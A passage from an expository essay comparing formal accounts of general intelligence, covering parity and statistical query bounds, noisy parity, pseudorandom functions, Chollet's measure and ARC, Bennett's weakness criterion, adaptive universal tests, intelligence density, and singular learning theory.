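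A single predictor can at least learn any two such classes. If it always follows whichever of the two classes' predictors has made fewer mistakes so far, it makes at most 2M + 1 mistakes, where M is the number made by the better one. A single agent, however, may not be able to learn two classes that are each learnable. Each of the two trap environments is easy to learn on its own, because the best policy is to choose A in one and B in the other, but no agent can learn the class that contains both. A largest learnable class would have to include both environments, so it can't exist.

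Predicting sequences from a wider class may also take more time and memory. Kosoy's class of interleaved sequences allows faster prediction with less memory than the wider class based on evenly spaced copying, but she leaves open whether this difference is unavoidable or a limitation of her methods. If it is unavoidable, the widest feasible class will depend on whether time or memory is scarcer.

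A defender of the account can give up on a single scale and compare only learners whose classes are nested. If one learner handles everything another does and more, about as efficiently, it is more general by any measure of width. Kosoy's chunk-copying predictor is more general in this sense than her predictor for automata that read the leading digit first, because it can handle all of those automata's sequences, in every base, with mistake bounds that differ only by modest factors. This reply is sound, but it leaves many learners unranked, such as a good chess player and a good cook.

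Alternatively, the class could be wide relative to the problems that arise in the world. Kosoy points out that a predictor without specialised knowledge must rely on patterns common to many subjects, and suggests hierarchical structure as one such pattern. On this view, a class is wide if it covers most problems with that structure, even if it is a tiny part of what is computable. This view assumes that the world has this structure, which is an empirical claim that needs evidence.

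A more ambitious reply is that different attempts to define a wide class may turn out to agree. This happened with computation, where quite different-looking definitions picked out the same functions. As small-scale evidence, the number of chunks and the size of the smallest set of joining rules never differ by more than a logarithmic factor, so a good predictor for one measure is a good predictor for the other. But Kosoy found that just reversing the order in which an automaton reads digits gives a substantially different measure that needs a different algorithm. We don't yet know whether richer languages will converge. If they did, their common class could be a natural standard, as polynomial time is for computation, though it would still not be the largest possible class.

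## On which problems do the two accounts disagree?

The simplicity account favours problems with short descriptions, and the tractability account favours problems that a learner can feasibly solve. A problem can have both properties, neither, or only one of the two, so there are four kinds of case.

| | Tractable | Not tractable |
|---|---|---|
| **Short description** | Parity | Pseudorandom functions, the password game, and probably parity with noisy labels |
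| **Long description** | A linear classifier with 1,000 arbitrary weights | A random table |

Whether a description is short or long is a matter of degree. The short ones here take around a hundred bits, and the long ones take 20,000 or more. The size of a problem is the length of its inputs, or of the password.

### Parity

The lamp with 100 switches follows a parity rule, lighting up when an odd number of certain switches are on. To describe any such rule, one can write a 1 for each switch that matters and a 0 for each that doesn't. That takes 100 bits, plus a short program that checks whether an odd number of the relevant switches are on.

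A small version with three switches shows how to find the rule. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for the switches that matter and 0 for the others, and count 1 + 1 as 0, since the lamp depends only on whether the number of relevant switches that are on is odd or even. Suppose the lamp is on when only switches 1 and 2 are on, off when only 2 and 3 are on, and off when all three are on. These examples give the equations s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 0 and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0. Adding the first and third gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 1, and the first gives s₁ = 0, so the lamp depends on switches 2 and 3.

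Gaussian elimination finds the rule for 100 switches in about a million steps. With random switch settings, 100 examples determine the rule only about 29% of the time, but 110 do so more than 99.9% of the time.

A statistical query learner queries the fraction of all examples that have some property, such as "switch 1 is on and the lamp is lit". Each answer may be wrong by up to a fixed tolerance, and the learner has no access to individual examples. Kearns introduced this kind of learner in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* because averages are robust to wrong labels. He proved that anything it can learn efficiently can also be learned efficiently from data with randomly flipped labels. The restriction to queries seems mild because nearly every class then known to be efficiently learnable, with the notable exception of parity, turned out to be learnable this way.

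Averages reveal so little about parity because different parity rules are uncorrelated, so any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose the lamp depends on switches 2 and 3, and a learner guesses that it depends on switches 1, 2 and 3. The guess is correct whenever switch 1 is off and wrong whenever it is on. With 100 switches, a guess that is wrong about only one of them is right half the time, like any other wrong guess, so the learner gets no sign that it is close.

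More complicated queries hardly help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the intuition in terms of Fourier analysis. The squares of a query's correlations with all the parity rules add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² rules can have a correlation of τ or more with it. If the tolerance τ is one in a thousand, an uninformative answer to a query rules out at most about a million of the 2^100 rules. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, states the exact bound, which Blum, Furst and colleagues proved in 1994. A learner needs at least

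(dτ² − 1)/2

queries, where d is the number of uncorrelated rules. For 100 switches and the same tolerance, that is about 6 × 10^23 queries, which would take 20 million years at a billion per second. The bound depends on no unproved assumption, and it holds even if the learner has unlimited computing time between queries. It also covers gradient-based training with only approximate access to the data, as *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out.

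Other classes are hard for statistical query learners because they contain parity rules. Reyzin's example is decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree with 1,023 questions can compute the parity of any 10 bits of the input, so for 1,024-bit inputs, trees of this size can represent more than 10^23 parity rules.

### Parity with noisy labels

Wrong labels seem to make parity hard even for a learner that sees single examples. Gaussian elimination adds equations together, and a sum is correct only if an even number of its labels are wrong. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, show that a sum of s labels is correct with probability

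1/2 + (1 − 2η)^s / 2,

where η is the probability that a label is wrong. If η is 0.1, a sum of two labels is correct 82% of the time. Working out one switch from 100 examples typically takes a sum of about 50 labels, which is correct only 50.0007% of the time.

Blum and colleagues found a better method that collects many more examples in order to use shorter sums. For instance, it can divide the 100 switches into four blocks of 25. Adding two examples with the same settings in a block cancels that block. With about 134 million examples, the method can usually build a sum of eight examples that isolates one switch. Such a sum is correct 58% of the time, so a majority vote over many repetitions gives the right answer.

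This is feasible for 100 switches but not for 1,000, where each of the eight blocks would be 125 switches long and the method would need more than 2^125 examples. Using more blocks makes each one shorter, but each sum then combines more noisy examples and is closer to chance. Reyzin reports a widespread belief that no efficient method exists, and cryptographers have proposed encryption schemes based on the problem. The obstacle is computing time. The rule is no longer than it would be without noise, and with 100 switches, a few hundred noisy examples would be enough for a learner that had time to test all 2^100 subsets.

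### Short rules that no feasible learner can find

A pseudorandom function has a short secret key, but no fast program can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) shows how to build one from a generator that stretches k random bits into 2k bits that look random. The function runs the generator on its k-bit key and keeps the left half of the result if the first input bit is 0, or the right half if it is 1. It then runs the generator on that half and uses the second input bit to choose again. After k rounds, the remaining k bits are the output. With a 128-bit key, each output takes 128 runs of the generator, whereas a table of all the outputs would fill 2^135 bits.

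Goldreich and colleagues also devised an exam for learners. A learner may ask for the outputs at as many inputs as it has time for. It then chooses a new input, receives either the true output or k random bits, and must guess which it received. If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner guesses correctly noticeably more than half the time, even though it chose its own examples.

Learning some much simpler rules would also break well-known encryption systems. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, imagine an eavesdropper, Eve, as the learner. Alice publishes a program for encrypting messages and keeps the decryption key secret. Eve can encrypt messages with the program, so she can make as many examples of decryption as she wants. If she could learn the decryption rule from them, she could read messages sent to Alice.

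They use this idea to prove that an efficient learner for Boolean formulas, finite automata or a simplified kind of neural network could break the RSA encryption system. The result holds whatever form the learner's hypotheses take, and even if the learner predicts only slightly better than chance. The proofs use rules and inputs taken from cryptography, so they don't show how often such hard problems occur elsewhere.

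The password game from *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is hard even without cryptographic assumptions. An agent enters a password one bit at a time and gets a reward only if the whole password is correct. After a wrong attempt, it starts again. A 20-bit password has 1,048,576 possibilities, so an agent that never repeats a guess needs about half a million attempts on average, or more than ten million key presses. Each extra bit doubles the number of attempts.

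The game's description consists of a few rules and the 20-bit password. The game has no traps, and an agent that knows the password can reach the reward in 20 key presses. So a short description and quick routes between states don't guarantee small regret.

With unlimited computing time, a learner could find a pseudorandom function's key by testing every possible key on a few examples. Extra computing time doesn't help in the password game, because a wrong attempt rules out only that one password. AIXI's prior favours patterned passwords, such as alternating 0s and 1s, but even AIXI needs half a million attempts on average across all passwords. A statistical query learner has a similar problem with parity, since a wrong guess doesn't help it choose the next one.

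### Long rules, easy and hard

A linear classifier multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. Describing one with 1,000 arbitrary weights of 20 bits each takes about 20,000 bits, 200 times as many as parity with 100 switches. It is still easy to learn, even from statistical queries.

Kearns gives a method for learning a linear rule when inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The rule's weights can be treated as an arrow in 1,000-dimensional space. Two rules disagree on a share of inputs equal to the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees. The learner picks 1,000 trial rules whose arrows point in independent directions, and asks how often each disagrees with the true labels. If a trial rule disagrees on one third of inputs, its arrow is 60 degrees from the true rule's arrow. Together, the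 1,000 angles determine the direction of the true rule's arrow, and the rule's answers depend only on that direction.

This takes 1,000 queries, compared with 6 × 10^23 for the much shorter parity rule. For an error rate of about 1%, the answers to the queries must be accurate to around one part in 100,000, which is demanding but feasible. The method works because a linear rule that is nearly right gives the right output for nearly all inputs, so averages show how close a guess is to the correct rule. According to Reyzin, statistical query learners can also learn linear rules when the inputs follow other distributions.

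A random table assigns the result of a coin toss to every possible input. For 20-bit inputs, the table has about a million entries, and there is almost certainly no description of it much shorter than the table itself. No learner can beat chance on entries it hasn't seen. Kearns and Valiant call decryption a "fair" learning problem because a small circuit can decrypt the messages, and they contrast it with a code that relies on a large table of random bits.

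A learner could still memorise the table. Memorising would count as tractable if we measured a problem's size by its description length, because the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the table's length. But it is intractable when we measure size by the length of the inputs, because each extra input bit doubles the table's length.

### Which failures count against a learner

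| Problem that a learner fails | Simplicity account (outcome reading) | Tractability account | Could a feasible learner succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Counts against it | Counts if the chosen class includes parity | Yes |
| Noisy parity or a pseudorandom function | Counts against it | Doesn't count | Probably not, for large sizes |
| The password game | Hardly counts, since AIXI does no better on average | Doesn't count | Not for long passwords |
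| Linear classifiers | One rule hardly counts, but the whole family may | Counts if the chosen class includes them | Yes |
| Random tables | Hardly counts, since AIXI can't predict unseen entries either | Doesn't count | Only by memorising small tables |

Each classifier in the linear classifier entry has a 20,000-bit description, so Legg and Hutter's score, Υ, gives it a weight of about 2^(−20,000), and failing to learn it barely lowers a learner's score. But learners usually succeed or fail on whole families of rules, and this family contains 2^20,000 classifiers. Suppose it takes c bits to specify "a linear classifier with the following weights". The family's total weight is then at least 2^(−c), which can be far more than the weight of any single parity rule. A learner therefore can't have a high Υ if it fails on a simple family of rules, even if each rule in the family is long.

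On the outcome reading, the accounts disagree most about noisy parity and pseudorandom functions. AIXI, with unlimited time, would find the subset or the key, so a feasible learner that fails to find it gets a lower score. Under the tractability account, the failure doesn't matter, because no efficient learner could have succeeded. The tractability account seems more useful here for comparing real systems, because a problem that every feasible system fails can't help to decide which of them are general.

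Under the mechanism reading, the two accounts also disagree about a learner that considers only linear rules and assigns them equal prior probability. It can learn any of these rules efficiently, so it succeeds under the tractability account. But its inductive bias is far from the Solomonoff prior, which strongly prefers classifiers whose weights follow a pattern and also includes short nonlinear rules such as parity.

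### Tractable for which kind of learner?

Parity is easy for a learner that sees single examples and practically impossible for one that sees only approximate averages. Letting the second learner ask about small groups of examples makes little difference. Blum and colleagues prove that if the group size grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length, the learner can learn only classes that it could already predict noticeably better than chance with ordinary queries, and parity is not one of them.

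However, *Quantum statistical query learning* (2020) shows that a quantum version of the learner can learn parity easily. This learner sends the oracle a measurement to perform on a quantum state that encodes all the examples at once. One query per switch is enough, so 100 switches take 100 queries, even if the answers are off by as much as a third.

Whether finite automata can be learned efficiently also depends on the learner's access to data. Kearns and Valiant showed that no efficient algorithm can learn them from random examples if RSA is secure. But efficient algorithms exist for learners that can choose their own tests and receive counterexamples.

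Whether a problem is tractable therefore depends on the kind of learner, including what data it can obtain. Judging each system by what is tractable for its own kind is too lenient, because a learner that ignores its data and always answers "yes" would be as general as any learner of its kind could be. A stricter standard counts a problem as tractable if some efficient program could learn it from the data available to the system, before the system reduces them to averages. By that standard, a statistical query learner given noise-free examples of parity fails at a tractable problem.

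## What do other formal definitions count as general?

A learner that solves parity may have discovered Gaussian elimination itself, or a programmer may have built the method in. An outcome criterion rates both learners equally, while Chollet's definition rates the one that started with less built-in knowledge higher.

### Efficiency in acquiring skill

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. The score is the average, over a chosen set of tasks, of

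ω · θ · Σ Pr(C) · GD / (P + E), summed over curricula C.

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the evaluator places on solving it. A curriculum is one possible course of practice. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a system that reaches θ half the time receives about half the credit.

The other three terms are fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. P, for priors, is the share of that program that the untrained system already contains. E, for experience, is the share that practice supplies, where repeated information counts again only if the system failed to absorb it before. GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share still missing when the untrained system is combined with the shortest program that handles every practice case perfectly.

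Suppose the shortest solution takes 1,000 bits, and three learners all reach the same skill. The numbers are invented.

| Learner | Built in | Supplied by practice | Still missing | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 100 bits | 900 bits | 600 bits | 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.60 |
| Specialist | 800 bits | 200 bits | 100 bits | 0.1 / 1.0 = 0.10 |
| Forgetful newcomer | 100 bits | 1,900 bits | 600 bits | 0.6 / 2.0 = 0.30 |

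The newcomer and the specialist have the same denominator because each must get all 1,000 bits from some source. The specialist scores lower because its developers left it less to generalise to. The forgetful newcomer's score is halved because it needs the same lessons repeatedly.

Chollet uses description length to measure information, but he doesn't recommend short hypotheses. In his example, a learner sees that −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The short rule "true if x is above 0" fits both points but gives the wrong answer at −0.1, where the correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels −0.1 correctly. Chollet argues that preparing for an uncertain future requires a longer program.

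If the shortest program that fits the practice cases also solves the whole task, GD is zero and the task adds nothing to any learner's score. Parity is such a task, because after 1,000 random examples of the lamp with 100 switches, the shortest rule that fits is almost certainly the true one. A learner that always returns the shortest fitting program would therefore score zero on every task, although it comes close to the ideal of the simplicity account. That score seems too low, because finding the parity rule is an achievement beyond any feasible statistical query learner.

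A lookup table also scores close to zero, because its generalisation difficulty (GD) is tiny. If developers fill the table in advance, it already contains the solution. If the table fills up through practice, it succeeds only after the practice cases cover nearly every situation, and by then the shortest program that handles them is nearly the whole solution. The experience term alone would not penalise the table properly. After a few hundred examples of the lamp, the table contains enough information to determine the rule, so the astronomical number of examples it still needs would count as almost no further experience. Chollet's formula, like Achille and Soatto's for the value of training data, measures information but not the work of extracting it. Chollet mentions computing time, energy and risk as possible additions.

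For neural networks, Chollet applies the formula to the training algorithm. He calls the frozen network a "skill program", which has skill but no intelligence. A language model that learns new tasks from its input is harder to classify. If the system consists of the frozen network and its growing input, everything useful that the network learned in training counts as priors.

Natural selection would score low on Chollet's measure. He describes it as a very low-bandwidth channel from the environment to the genes that can record only features that stay stable over long periods. If we treat organisms as the skill programs that selection produces, its experience term is very large, because it is exposed to much the same information in every generation and retains little of it.

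### What ARC scores measure

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, because description length is uncomputable. He designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure something similar. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must infer the rule and draw the output grid for a new input. The original corpus had 400 training tasks and 600 evaluation tasks, 200 of them private.

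ARC is designed to control for priors and experience. The tasks assume only the knowledge about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry that Chollet thinks people are born with. They avoid language and learned symbols. Every evaluation task is new to the test-taker and, ideally, to its developers. But the score is the share of tasks solved, with no deduction for what the system learned beforehand.

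The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the test, released the third version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. In this version, the test-taker acts in unfamiliar environments that people can solve. The leading AI models scored below 1% at release, although such models had done very well on the first version. A high score on the first version therefore did not show that a model could pick up every new skill that people find easy.

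A score can also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what the model sees. For example, the same model might solve 60% of the tasks with a plain harness and nearly all of them with a more elaborate one.

Each score then measures the model and harness together. Chollet's formula treats the harness as part of the initial system, so any information the harness contains about the solutions counts as priors. But a harness could also help by keeping better notes, without containing anything about the puzzles. P would then barely rise while the success rate rose sharply, so the formula would rate the combined system as more intelligent. We couldn't tell from the two percentages alone whether the harness had helped by supplying information about the solutions or by keeping better notes.

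The same uncertainty affects any rise in scores from one generation of models to the next. Newer models may learn more from each observation, which would make them more intelligent by Chollet's definition, but if their training gave them more information about puzzles of this kind, part of the gain is prior knowledge, which the definition controls for. Keeping the test tasks private prevents a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising on similar puzzles. Applying the definition would require an estimate of how much relevant information each model brought to the test, which the percentage of tasks solved doesn't provide. A high score is good evidence that a system gained skill at unfamiliar tasks, but weaker evidence about how efficiently it did so.

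### The weakest hypothesis

Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, rejects short description as the guide to generalisation. He proposes choosing the weakest hypothesis that fits, meaning the one compatible with the most outcomes. If Z(r) is the set of statements compatible with a rule r in some finite vocabulary, the rule's weakness is

w(r) = |Z(r)|.

The learner picks a rule with the largest w among those that give exactly the correct decisions in known situations. Bennett compares it with a learner that prefers short rules, using an example with six possible outcomes. One rule takes one symbol to write and is compatible with two of the outcomes, and another takes two symbols and is compatible with four. Both give the correct decisions in the known situations. The learner that prefers short rules picks the one-symbol rule, while Bennett's picks the two-symbol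 rule because its w is larger.

Bennett's proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely and counts those that a rule could handle. Suppose a larger task might require any combination of 10 further decisions, giving 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities. A rule that permits 8 of these decisions covers 2^8 = 256 combinations, or 25%. A stricter rule that permits only 5 covers 32, or about 3%. Bennett concludes that the weakest rule is the most likely to generalise, and that an agent which always chooses it is the most intelligent possible.

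He also ran an experiment with strings of four input bits and four output bits that followed the rules of binary addition or multiplication. Each operation had 16 correct strings. The program received some of them, found both the weakest and the shortest rule that fitted them, and used each rule to restore a missing bit in all 16. The table gives the share of trials in which a rule recovered exactly the correct strings.

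| Strings given | Addition, weakest rule | Addition, shortest rule | Multiplication, weakest rule | Multiplication, shortest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

Each percentage is based on 75 to 256 trials. The weakest rule did about as well as the shortest on addition with 6 strings, and clearly better with 14. But "shortest" here means the fewest statements in a small logical language. Solomonoff's prior measures length on a universal computer, where addition has a short program that works for numbers of any size, so the experiment doesn't compare weakness with the simplicity account. Bennett considers a direct comparison impossible because it would bring back the dependence on an interpreter that he wants to avoid.

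The proof has its own weakness. Bennett says that a rule generalises if it permits exactly the correct decisions in the new situations. For any fixed list of new situations, each rule permits one set of decisions, so if all answers are equally likely, a weaker rule is no more likely than a stronger one to permit the correct set. The weaker rule's advantage seems to come from counting the different situations that might arise. In the No Free Lunch example, f(x) = x and the odd cubic rule each permit 19 input–output pairs, so they are equally weak by that measure, and the criterion gives no reason to expect f(0) = 0.

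Weakness can also depend on the vocabulary. If one rule permits everything that another does and more, it is weaker in any vocabulary. But suppose one rule permits three outcomes and another permits four others. If a finer vocabulary splits one of the first rule's outcomes into three, that rule now permits five and becomes the weaker one. Bennett would answer that the vocabulary is the agent's physical circuitry, so it isn't arbitrary for a given agent. But the weakest rule could still differ between agents with different bodies.

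A table of memorised decisions is the opposite of what Bennett recommends, because it is compatible only with those decisions. A trained network would count as general if its training selected the weakest rule that fitted the data. Bennett suggests training networks to do this, though he admits that finding weak rules takes a lot of computing in general.

*What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) uses natural selection to explain why simple rules often generalise even if simplicity isn't the cause. An organism has room for only a finite vocabulary, and selection favours organisms that predict well, so short expressions come to represent weak constraints that are useful in many situations. On this view evolution tends towards weak rules, but Bennett's definition requires a system to always choose the weakest.

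### A test that adapts to the agent

Nobody can administer Legg and Hutter's measure as it stands. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) redesigns it as a test that can be stopped at any time and gives a better estimate the longer it runs.

They first object that the definition puts too much weight on the simplest environments. By their estimate, the 16 or so simplest would carry about 95% of the total weight. An agent that solved every environment below 20 bits of complexity and none above would then score higher than one that did reasonably well everywhere. Many of the simplest environments are also useless for comparing agents because they give the same reward whatever the agent does.

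Their substitute for K adds a charge for slow environments, as Levin's complexity does:

Kt^max(μ, n) = the smallest value of ℓ(p) + log₂(longest response time in the first n rounds),

over all programs p that run environment μ. A 20-bit program that never takes more than 1,024 steps to respond has a complexity of at most 30. The test draws m environments, with simpler ones more likely, and the basic score is

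(1/m) · Σ v(π, μ),

where v(π, μ) is agent π's average reward per round. Earlier versions of the test multiply each reward by a correction for difficulty and time, which the adaptive version is meant to make unnecessary.

In every environment, an agent's actions must always be able to change its later rewards within a set number of rounds. Rewards must also range from −1 to 1 and average zero for an agent that acts at random. In one example, a robot has three buttons, each under a cell. Pressing the button under a white ball earns 1, pressing the one under a black ball loses 1, and pressing the remaining button earns nothing. The white ball is in the left cell half the time, and the black ball is never there. A robot that always presses left averages 0.5, one that always presses the middle averages −0.25, and one that presses at random averages 0. A robot that learns to follow the white ball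 averages 1.

The test starts with the simplest environments and very short time slots, perhaps a microsecond long. The slots grow until the agent has time to act, so the test suits both fast programs and slow animals. Difficulty rises after positive rewards and falls after negative ones, in proportion to their size. This prevents an agent from repeatedly losing by a small margin to return to easy environments and collect high scores there.

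An agent could also trick the test by acting at random until its average reward was positive and then stopping. To prevent this, the test counts fewer of the agent's actions the longer it stays idle. If an agent makes ten moves in the first 6 seconds of a minute and then rests, only its first move counts at the end of the minute.

The test never repeats an environment, so an agent can't memorise one during the test. This also weakens Hibbard's objection, in which a specially built computer gives half the total weight to chess. In a test with 100 different environments, chess can contribute only 1% of the score. Someone could still choose a computer that fills the test with variants of chess, so the score still depends on the choice of computer.

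A lookup table prepared in advance can do well until the test gets harder than the table covers. A frozen network that sorts photographs would do no better than chance, but a network that learns from its recent input could score well. Natural selection could in principle take the test if each generation's behaviour counted as an action. It would need many generations for each environment, but the time slots can grow to any length.

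*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes a working version, which was given to people and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the long-run value of each action, to check whether the scores reflected the real difference in intelligence between them. This check is sensible for any universal test, because one that failed to separate people from a simple algorithm would be measuring something other than intelligence.

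### Independent outputs per bit

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, rates a system by how much it can do for its size. Its intelligence density is

I(S) = log₂ N(S) / C(S),

where C(S) is the length of the system's complete description and N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can produce for different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to describe the other more briefly.

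Multiplication is an example. A table of the products of single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is 6.6/700, or about 0.01. Extending the table to two-digit numbers makes it about 200 times as long but doubles the logarithm of the number of outputs, so its density falls to about 0.0001. The method taught in school needs the small table and some rules for carrying, perhaps 800 bits in all, and works for numbers of any length. Its density for n-digit numbers is about 6.6n/800, which is 0.08 for ten digits and 8 for a thousand.

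Choi says that a system "knows" a domain if its description stays fixed while its independent outputs grow without limit. The method taught in school knows multiplication, but a lookup table doesn't. A circuit for adding n-bit numbers doesn't know addition either, because longer numbers need a larger circuit. A table of replies to every possible 100-word conversation, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would have a density of about 10^(−400). Choi counts trained language models and human brains as knowing, since neither has to grow to produce further outputs.

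The formula doesn't require the outputs to be correct. Choi treats correctness separately and calls a system with diverging density and wrong answers a powerful but poorly calibrated generaliser. But a program that copies its input also passes. It takes a few bits to describe, and different random inputs give independent outputs, so its density grows without limit and exceeds that of the multiplication method. Requiring correct outputs would not exclude this program in the domain "repeat what you receive", where copying is the right answer. Density is not informative about general intelligence without a separate measure of how varied or difficult a domain is.

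The formula also leaves out learning. Choi explicitly disregards whether a programmer, training or evolution produced the system, so the measure can rate a frozen network or an organism, but not the outer process that produced it. He regards Legg and Hutter's measure as a complement that covers the ability to adapt to different environments.

### Variants and rivals

| Definition | What it rates | Role of description length | Nearest account |
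|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | A learner or outer process | Measures information in priors, practice and solutions | Neither, though it values learning from little data |
| Weakness | A learner's choice of hypothesis | None | A rival to simplicity |
| Anytime test | An agent's rewards | Selects environments, with a charge for slow ones | Simplicity, judged by outcome |
| Intelligence density | A fixed system | Measures the system's size | Neither |

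Bennett groups Chollet's definition with Legg and Hutter's because both use description length and so depend on the choice of interpreter. He is right about the dependence, but the two definitions use description length for different purposes. Legg and Hutter give more weight to environments with short descriptions, whereas Chollet measures how much of a solution the learner had to supply and gives no credit for finding the shortest rule that fits. Chollet's definition has more in common with the part of the tractability account that limits data, but it lacks that account's limit on computing time and its guarantee across a whole class of environments.

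Hernández-Orallo and Dowe consider time mainly to make testing possible. Their score estimates an agent's performance under a time-limited simplicity weighting, without a proof that the agent will keep succeeding as environments grow. Bennett's criterion is computable but can be far too slow to apply. None of these definitions is a version of the tractability account, because none requires near-optimal performance over a wide class with polynomial time and data.

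## Do neural networks favour simple programs?

On the mechanism reading of the simplicity account, a learner is general if its inductive bias approximates the Solomonoff prior. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons, and its parameters, mostly weights on the connections between neurons, determine which function it computes. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit the data. Usually many settings of the parameters fit equally well but give different outputs for new inputs. Which function training finds depends on how much of the parameter space each function occupies and on the route training takes through that space. Most of the theory covers only how much of the space each function occupies.

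### How much room a simple function takes up

Suppose every program is a string of exactly 100 bits, and the computer ignores whatever follows a complete program. If a function's shortest program takes 20 bits, the other 80 bits can be anything, so at least 2^80 strings compute that function. If the shortest program takes 30 bits, about 2^70 strings do. Even though all strings are equally likely, a random string is therefore about 1,000 times as likely to compute the simpler function. The Solomonoff prior gives roughly the same ratio.

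In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob debate whether neural networks have a similar bias. Bushnaq argues that they do, because a function that needs only part of a network leaves the other parameters free to vary and so occupies exponentially more volume in parameter space. Choosing parameters uniformly at random would then resemble choosing a program from the Solomonoff prior. Bushnaq calls this a simplified story, not a rigorous argument, and it assumes that the network can act roughly like a universal computer with limited running time.

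The volumes are easy to work out for a single neuron. Suppose it takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each −1 or 1, and outputs "yes" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and "no" otherwise. Each of the three parameters, w₁, w₂ and b, is drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. With probability 1/6, |b| is greater than |w₁| + |w₂|, so the neuron gives the same output whatever the inputs.

| Kind of function | How many | Share of parameter space for each |
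|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" or always "no" | 2 | 1/12 |
| Copies or reverses one input | 4 | 1/12 |
| Combines both inputs with "and" or "or" | 8 | 1/16 |
| Parity: "yes" if the inputs differ, or if they match | 2 | 0 |

Each function that ignores an input takes up a third more parameter space than each one that combines both. But parity takes up none, although a very short program computes it. A few more neurons would let the network compute parity. Still, an architecture is like a description language in that it determines which functions count as simple, so the claim that networks favour simple functions is informative only if simplicity is measured independently of the architecture.

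According to Ebtekar and colleagues, Gon Buzaglo and others proved in 2024 that the functions a narrow network can compute occupy a disproportionately large part of a wide network's parameter space. Trying random parameters until the wide network fits the data will therefore tend to produce a function that a narrow network could compute. Small networks can directly encode small logic circuits, although a narrow network is not quite a short program.

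### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, makes the idea of volume exact. It applies to Bayesian learners, which start with a prior over parameters and reweight them by how well they predict the data. Let K(w) be the extra loss that parameters w are expected to have compared with the best parameters. (This K is not description length.) Let V(ε) be the share of the prior for which K(w) is below ε. As ε shrinks,

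V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. When λ is small, the region of nearly optimal parameters shrinks slowly as the required accuracy rises.

One simple network has a single neuron and outputs a · tanh(bx), where tanh is an S-shaped curve through the origin and the weights a and b lie between 0 and 1. If the true function is zero everywhere, the network fits it whenever either weight is zero, and about 0.8% of the square of possible weights has a product ab below 0.001. If the true function is the curve with a = b = 0.5, both weights have to be right, and requiring each to be within 0.001 leaves only 0.0004% of the square. Making both tolerances ten times smaller shrinks the region for zero by a factor of about 8 and the region for the curve by a factor of 100. The learning coefficient is 1/2 for zero and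 1 for the curve.

In an ordinary statistical model, where each setting of the d parameters gives a different function, λ is d/2. Researchers therefore read 2λ as the number of parameters a solution effectively uses. Watanabe proved that the total loss of a Bayesian learner on n examples is

(loss of the best parameters) + λ log₂ n − (m − 1) log₂ log₂ n + a remainder that doesn't grow with n,

in the same points as before, where giving the correct bit a probability of 1/2 loses one point. With a million examples, λ log₂ n is about 10 points for zero and 20 for the curve. The theorem requires a large number of examples drawn independently from one source, and a loss that varies very smoothly with the parameters.

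Joar Skalse, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), objects that this doesn't explain why networks generalise. Given a map from parameters to functions, the theory predicts which parameters a Bayesian learner will come to favour. It doesn't show that the favoured functions are simple or that they suit real problems. An artificial model with one weight w supports his point. It outputs g(x) + w^10, where g can be any function, however intricate. If g is the true function, the learning coefficient λ is only 1/20, compared with 1/2 for an ordinary one-parameter model. The model learns g with almost no data because its designer built g in. A small learning coefficient therefore indicates that a function is simple relative to the model, which may itself be complicated.

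### From parameter volume to description length

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) proves a direct link between the learning coefficient and Solomonoff's prior. The paper constructs a program that imitates a Bayesian learner by printing random data. The program starts with the whole parameter space and prints an example using the parameters at the centre. It then moves into smaller and smaller regions, choosing each with the probability that the prior gives it, and prints each new example using the parameters at the centre of the current region.

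The regions shrink fast enough that the error at step t, measured in natural logarithms, is at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, or about 1.64, even over infinitely many steps. The program's probability for any data is therefore within a factor of 5.2 of the Bayesian learner's. Since Solomonoff's mixture M includes this program,

loss of M ≤ (loss of the best parameters) + λ log₂ n − (m − 1) log₂ log₂ n + a remainder that doesn't grow with n.

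The remainder includes the length of the program that describes the model. In the artificial example, it would include the description of g, which contains the hidden complexity.

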